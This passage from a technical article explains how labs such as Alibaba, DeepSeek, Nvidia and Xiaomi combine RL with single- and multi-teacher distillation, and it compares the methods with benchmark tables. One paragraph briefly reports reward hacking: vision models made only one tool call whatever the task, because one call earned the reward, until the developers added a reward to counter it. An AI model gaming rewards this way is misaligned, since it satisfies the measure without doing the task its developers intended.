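3. **Merging two modes.** SFT taught the models to answer either with long reasoning or directly, as the user chooses. The reasoning examples were correct answers that the models from the second stage had written themselves.
4. **General RL.** The models practised more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and answering open-ended requests. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from a model that compared the answer with a reference, and some from a model trained on human preferences.

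The six smaller models skipped all of this and received only distillation, first offline and then on-policy. RL still shaped them indirectly, since their teachers had been trained with it.

One of the six, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but uses only 3 billion of them per token. It trails Qwen3-32B by 1.0 to 3.1 points on the two AIMEs, the multilingual AIME, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and Arena-Hard, a much smaller gap than Qwen3-8B's. So a student with no RL of its own can come very close to an RL-trained teacher, at least when their total parameter counts are similar.

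### Qwen3-VL and later models

Alibaba did add RL after distillation in Qwen3-VL, a family of models that also accept images and video. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), training began with SFT on about 1.2 million examples. The smaller models then went through the same two kinds of distillation as in Qwen3. This step used only text, but their reasoning about images also improved. The last stage was RL, first on about 30,000 problems with checkable answers and then on general tasks.

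The Qwen3-VL family has four ordinary models, of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and two that use only some of their parameters for each token. The description of the RL stage does not specify which models received it, but the team filtered the problems separately for each model it trained, removing those the model already solved more than 90% of the time. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduces the RL algorithm used for Qwen3-VL, reports consistent gains for models of various sizes and both types. Its detailed comparison uses Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which is the same size as a Qwen3 model that had no RL.

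At least some models below the flagship therefore received RL, and the small ones probably did too, though neither source confirms this for the 2-billion-parameter model. The comparison on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B does not show how much RL added to a distilled student, because it started from an early cold-start checkpoint and compared one RL algorithm with two others.

The model card for Qwen3.5-4B, from the next generation of Qwen models, lists the scale of RL among the advances behind the Qwen3.5 family. This suggests Alibaba was relying more on RL, but the claim covers the whole family, so it is weak evidence of how Alibaba trained the 4-billion-parameter model.

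### Passing the teacher, or having none

Some developers add RL because they want a model better than any available teacher. Before Qwen3, Alibaba's strongest reasoning model was QwQ-32B, so the company had no better teacher of its own. RL raised the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 flagship's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1, compared with 79.5 for QwQ-32B. Qwen3-32B also passed this teacher, reaching 83.8 after the same stage, even though it had no more parameters than QwQ-32B. The team had deliberately kept the cold start, the fine-tuning before RL, short, so these gains overstate what RL would have added to a fully distilled model. RL also raised the scores of R1's 32-billion-parameter student above R1's on both years of AIME.

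Nvidia gave the same reason for training Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model released in 2025. It first trained the model on R1's reasoning traces and then used RL, mainly on science problems. Nvidia reports a score of 76.0 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5 for R1. It skipped this reasoning RL for the smaller Llama-Nemotron models because distillation had worked better in early experiments at those sizes. Alibaba made a similar division between large and small models in Qwen3.

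Microsoft used far less RL for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model also from 2025. It first fine-tuned the model on more than a million answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. By Microsoft's measurements, about 90 GRPO updates on mathematics problems then raised the model's AIME 2025 score from 62.9 to 78.0. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, barely changed, from 53.8 to 53.1, as one would expect from RL that rewarded only mathematics. Guha and colleagues measured only 68.0 for the finished model on AIME 2025, so the mathematics gain may be smaller than Microsoft reported.

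### Behaviour that example answers teach poorly

General RL changed Qwen3-32B in a different way. The Qwen team tested the model's reasoning mode after each of its last three stages:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After merging modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| BFCL v3 (public tool-use test) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
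| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| Questions with false premises (Alibaba's own test) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

In the last stage, instruction following rose by 6.6 points and tool use by 15.1. Alibaba built the tool-use test itself, so that figure needs some caution, and the gain on the public test was only 1.9 points. The losses were small. AIME 2024 scores fell by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise, and most of the total drop of 2.4 points came earlier, from SFT. LiveCodeBench scores fell by 2.7 points over the two stages. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and says it accepted the loss in exchange for versatility.

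SFT had already improved most of these behaviours, so training on fixed answers does teach them to some extent. RL's advantage is that it can penalise errors in the model's own outputs. The Qwen3-VL team used general RL to correct false assumptions that SFT had strengthened, with tasks such as reading unusual clock faces and counting objects in surprising pictures. The team also wanted to stop the model from repeating itself or mixing languages. These faults were too rare for ordinary RL to correct efficiently, so the team collected prompts known to cause them and penalised every occurrence.

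Rewards can also teach models unwanted shortcuts. In early experiments with tools for examining images, models learned to make only one tool call regardless of the task, because one call was enough to earn the rewards for a correct answer and sound reasoning. The team added a third reward that compared the number of calls with an estimate of how many the task needed.

A small model can also learn these behaviours from a teacher that has them, without its own RL. The distilled Qwen3-8B scores 85.0 on IFEval, the same as Qwen3-32B after general RL, and 68.1 on BFCL v3, 2.2 points lower. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 86.5 on IFEval. These students went through both offline and on-policy distillation, so their final scores do not show how much each contributed. A developer still needs general RL for its flagship, but these scores suggest it can often skip that stage for its smaller models if the flagship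 is well trained.

### RL first, then distillation

Qwen3-32B's small losses in mathematics and code are a mild case of a common problem. Training a model on one skill can weaken another, and training it on all skills at once can create conflicting rewards. In 2026, several developers adopted the same solution. They make copies of one model, use RL to train each copy to specialise in one subject, and then distil all the specialists into a single student. Most call the last step multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

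*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives one of the clearest descriptions. DeepSeek applied the method to a model of 1.6 trillion parameters and another of 284 billion. Each specialist, in a subject such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, had a round of SFT and then GRPO. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using a different length limit and a different penalty for long answers in each case. Its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had then gone through RL on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek replaced that entire stage with distillation from more than ten specialists, which minimises

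$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th of $N$ specialists and $w_i$ is its weight. The student learns from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems, the coding specialist on programming problems, and so on.

DeepSeek also changed how it calculates the divergence. The version that Thinking Machines Lab describes uses only the token the student generated, which gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the teacher gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is about 0.37, but an estimate from a single token is 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise. According to DeepSeek, this noise often makes training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at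 every position.

Storing every teacher's probabilities for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when needed. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in a processor's memory at a time.

### How much the merged model keeps

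Xiaomi used this approach before DeepSeek-V4, in a 309-billion-parameter model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student before and after merging with the best teacher for each test:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
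| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | the student itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | the student itself | 86.2 |

On the first five tests, the merged model scores about the same as its teachers. Its 1.8-point lead on HMMT amounts to about half a problem. The clear exception is BrowseComp, where the student closed only a third of the gap to its teacher. That teacher was trained with SFT and the teachers for the first five tests with RL, but the table doesn't show whether this caused the difference. On five of the report's twelve tests, including creative writing, Xiaomi had no better teacher than the student itself, and the student's creative writing score fell.

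By default, Xiaomi also adds an ordinary RL reward to the teacher's signal. Each token's advantage is the usual on-policy distillation advantage plus a multiple of the advantage from the outcome reward. This reward may be why the student slightly outperforms a teacher in some cases. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 as a way to keep any one teacher from limiting the student.

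The best controlled test comes from *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Xiaomi and several universities. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on a broad set of examples, then used RL to make three specialists from the result, one each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. It then tried several ways of combining the three skills in one model, all starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The last column gives the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept, averaged over the three subjects.

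| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist in each subject | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 100% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 94% |
| RL on all subjects at once | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Combining weight changes | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 86% |
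| SFT on the specialists' answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 82% |
| RL on one subject after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Averaging weights | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 33% |

(IFBench is another test of following instructions. The two weight methods combine the specialists' parameters directly, with no further training.)

On-policy distillation scored highest, but only slightly above RL on all subjects at once (mixed RL). The two are almost level in mathematics, and the 1.6-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is 8 problems out of 500. Distillation had a clearer advantage in speed. It matched the specialists after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject to get close. These counts apparently exclude the RL used to train the specialists.

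SFT on the specialists' answers did well at following instructions but kept only 65% of the improvement in software engineering, compared with 95% for on-policy distillation. An agent that fixes bugs takes many actions in a row, so one would expect a student's own early mistakes to matter most here. The difference on the test is 23 problems, which is suggestive but not conclusive. When the model was instead trained on one subject after another, its accuracy in mathematics, the second subject, fell while it was learning software engineering.

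Unlike R1 and its students, these specialist teachers and their student have the same size and starting point. Ma and colleagues report that the shared starting point is critical for stable training. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that distillation loses little accuracy when teacher and student share a base model.

### Variations on the method

Nvidia uses merging alongside RL. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the student goes through SFT, RL and a first round of distillation. Nvidia then trains the specialists and runs the merging in repeated rounds. In its next release, Nvidia used merging after RL for the Super model but not for the Lightning model, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

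For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia started both the specialists and the student from a checkpoint that had already had 120 steps of RL. Four specialists were the teachers for 90% of the training mix, and an earlier version of the student was the teacher for the remaining 10%, presumably to limit forgetting. In the second of two stages, Nvidia softened the teacher's corrections by replacing the teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% frozen student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, the usual advantage is log 0.01, or about −4.6. The mixture gives the token a probability of 0.401, so the advantage is about −0.22. Even if the teacher's probability were far lower, the penalty would stay near this level as long as the student had not moved far from its frozen copy. Nvidia found that the mixture made training more stable.

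The South Korean company Upstage merged twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. Unlike Xiaomi, it used no outcome reward at this stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes divergence from the teacher as the entire training objective. According to the report, adding specialists does not increase the compute needed for merging, because each prompt goes to exactly one teacher and the number of answers to score stays the same. Upstage still has to train every specialist and keep it available.

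The Chinese company Z.ai uses distillation in GLM-5 to restore skills weakened by a sequence of RL stages. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a guide published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that the teacher is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which still has those skills. Thinking Machines Lab used the same idea to restore instruction following after training a model on company documents. The guide also describes a version with no separate teacher, which the company Cursor uses for its coding model Composer 2.5. Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt, then trains the model to make the same predictions without the hint.

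The labels "distilled" and "RL-trained" are therefore less informative than they were in early 2025. DeepSeek-V4's training ends with distillation, but much of what it learns at that stage comes from RL on models of its own size. Comparing it with a model whose training ends with RL would not measure the difference between the two methods.

### The dispute over Chinese models

A political argument about distillation concerns the gap between Chinese and American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek may have distilled its models without permission. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include data generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining. That statement covers only one model, and it doesn't rule out accidental use, because web pages can contain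 other models' answers. Even a full account of who copied what would not measure the capability gap between distillation and RL. When DeepSeek released V4, it estimated that its largest model trailed the leading ones in reasoning by about three to six months. That lag reflects all the differences between the companies, including their pretraining data, computing power and RL. To isolate the effect of copying, someone would have to train the same Chinese model again without any American outputs and compare the two.
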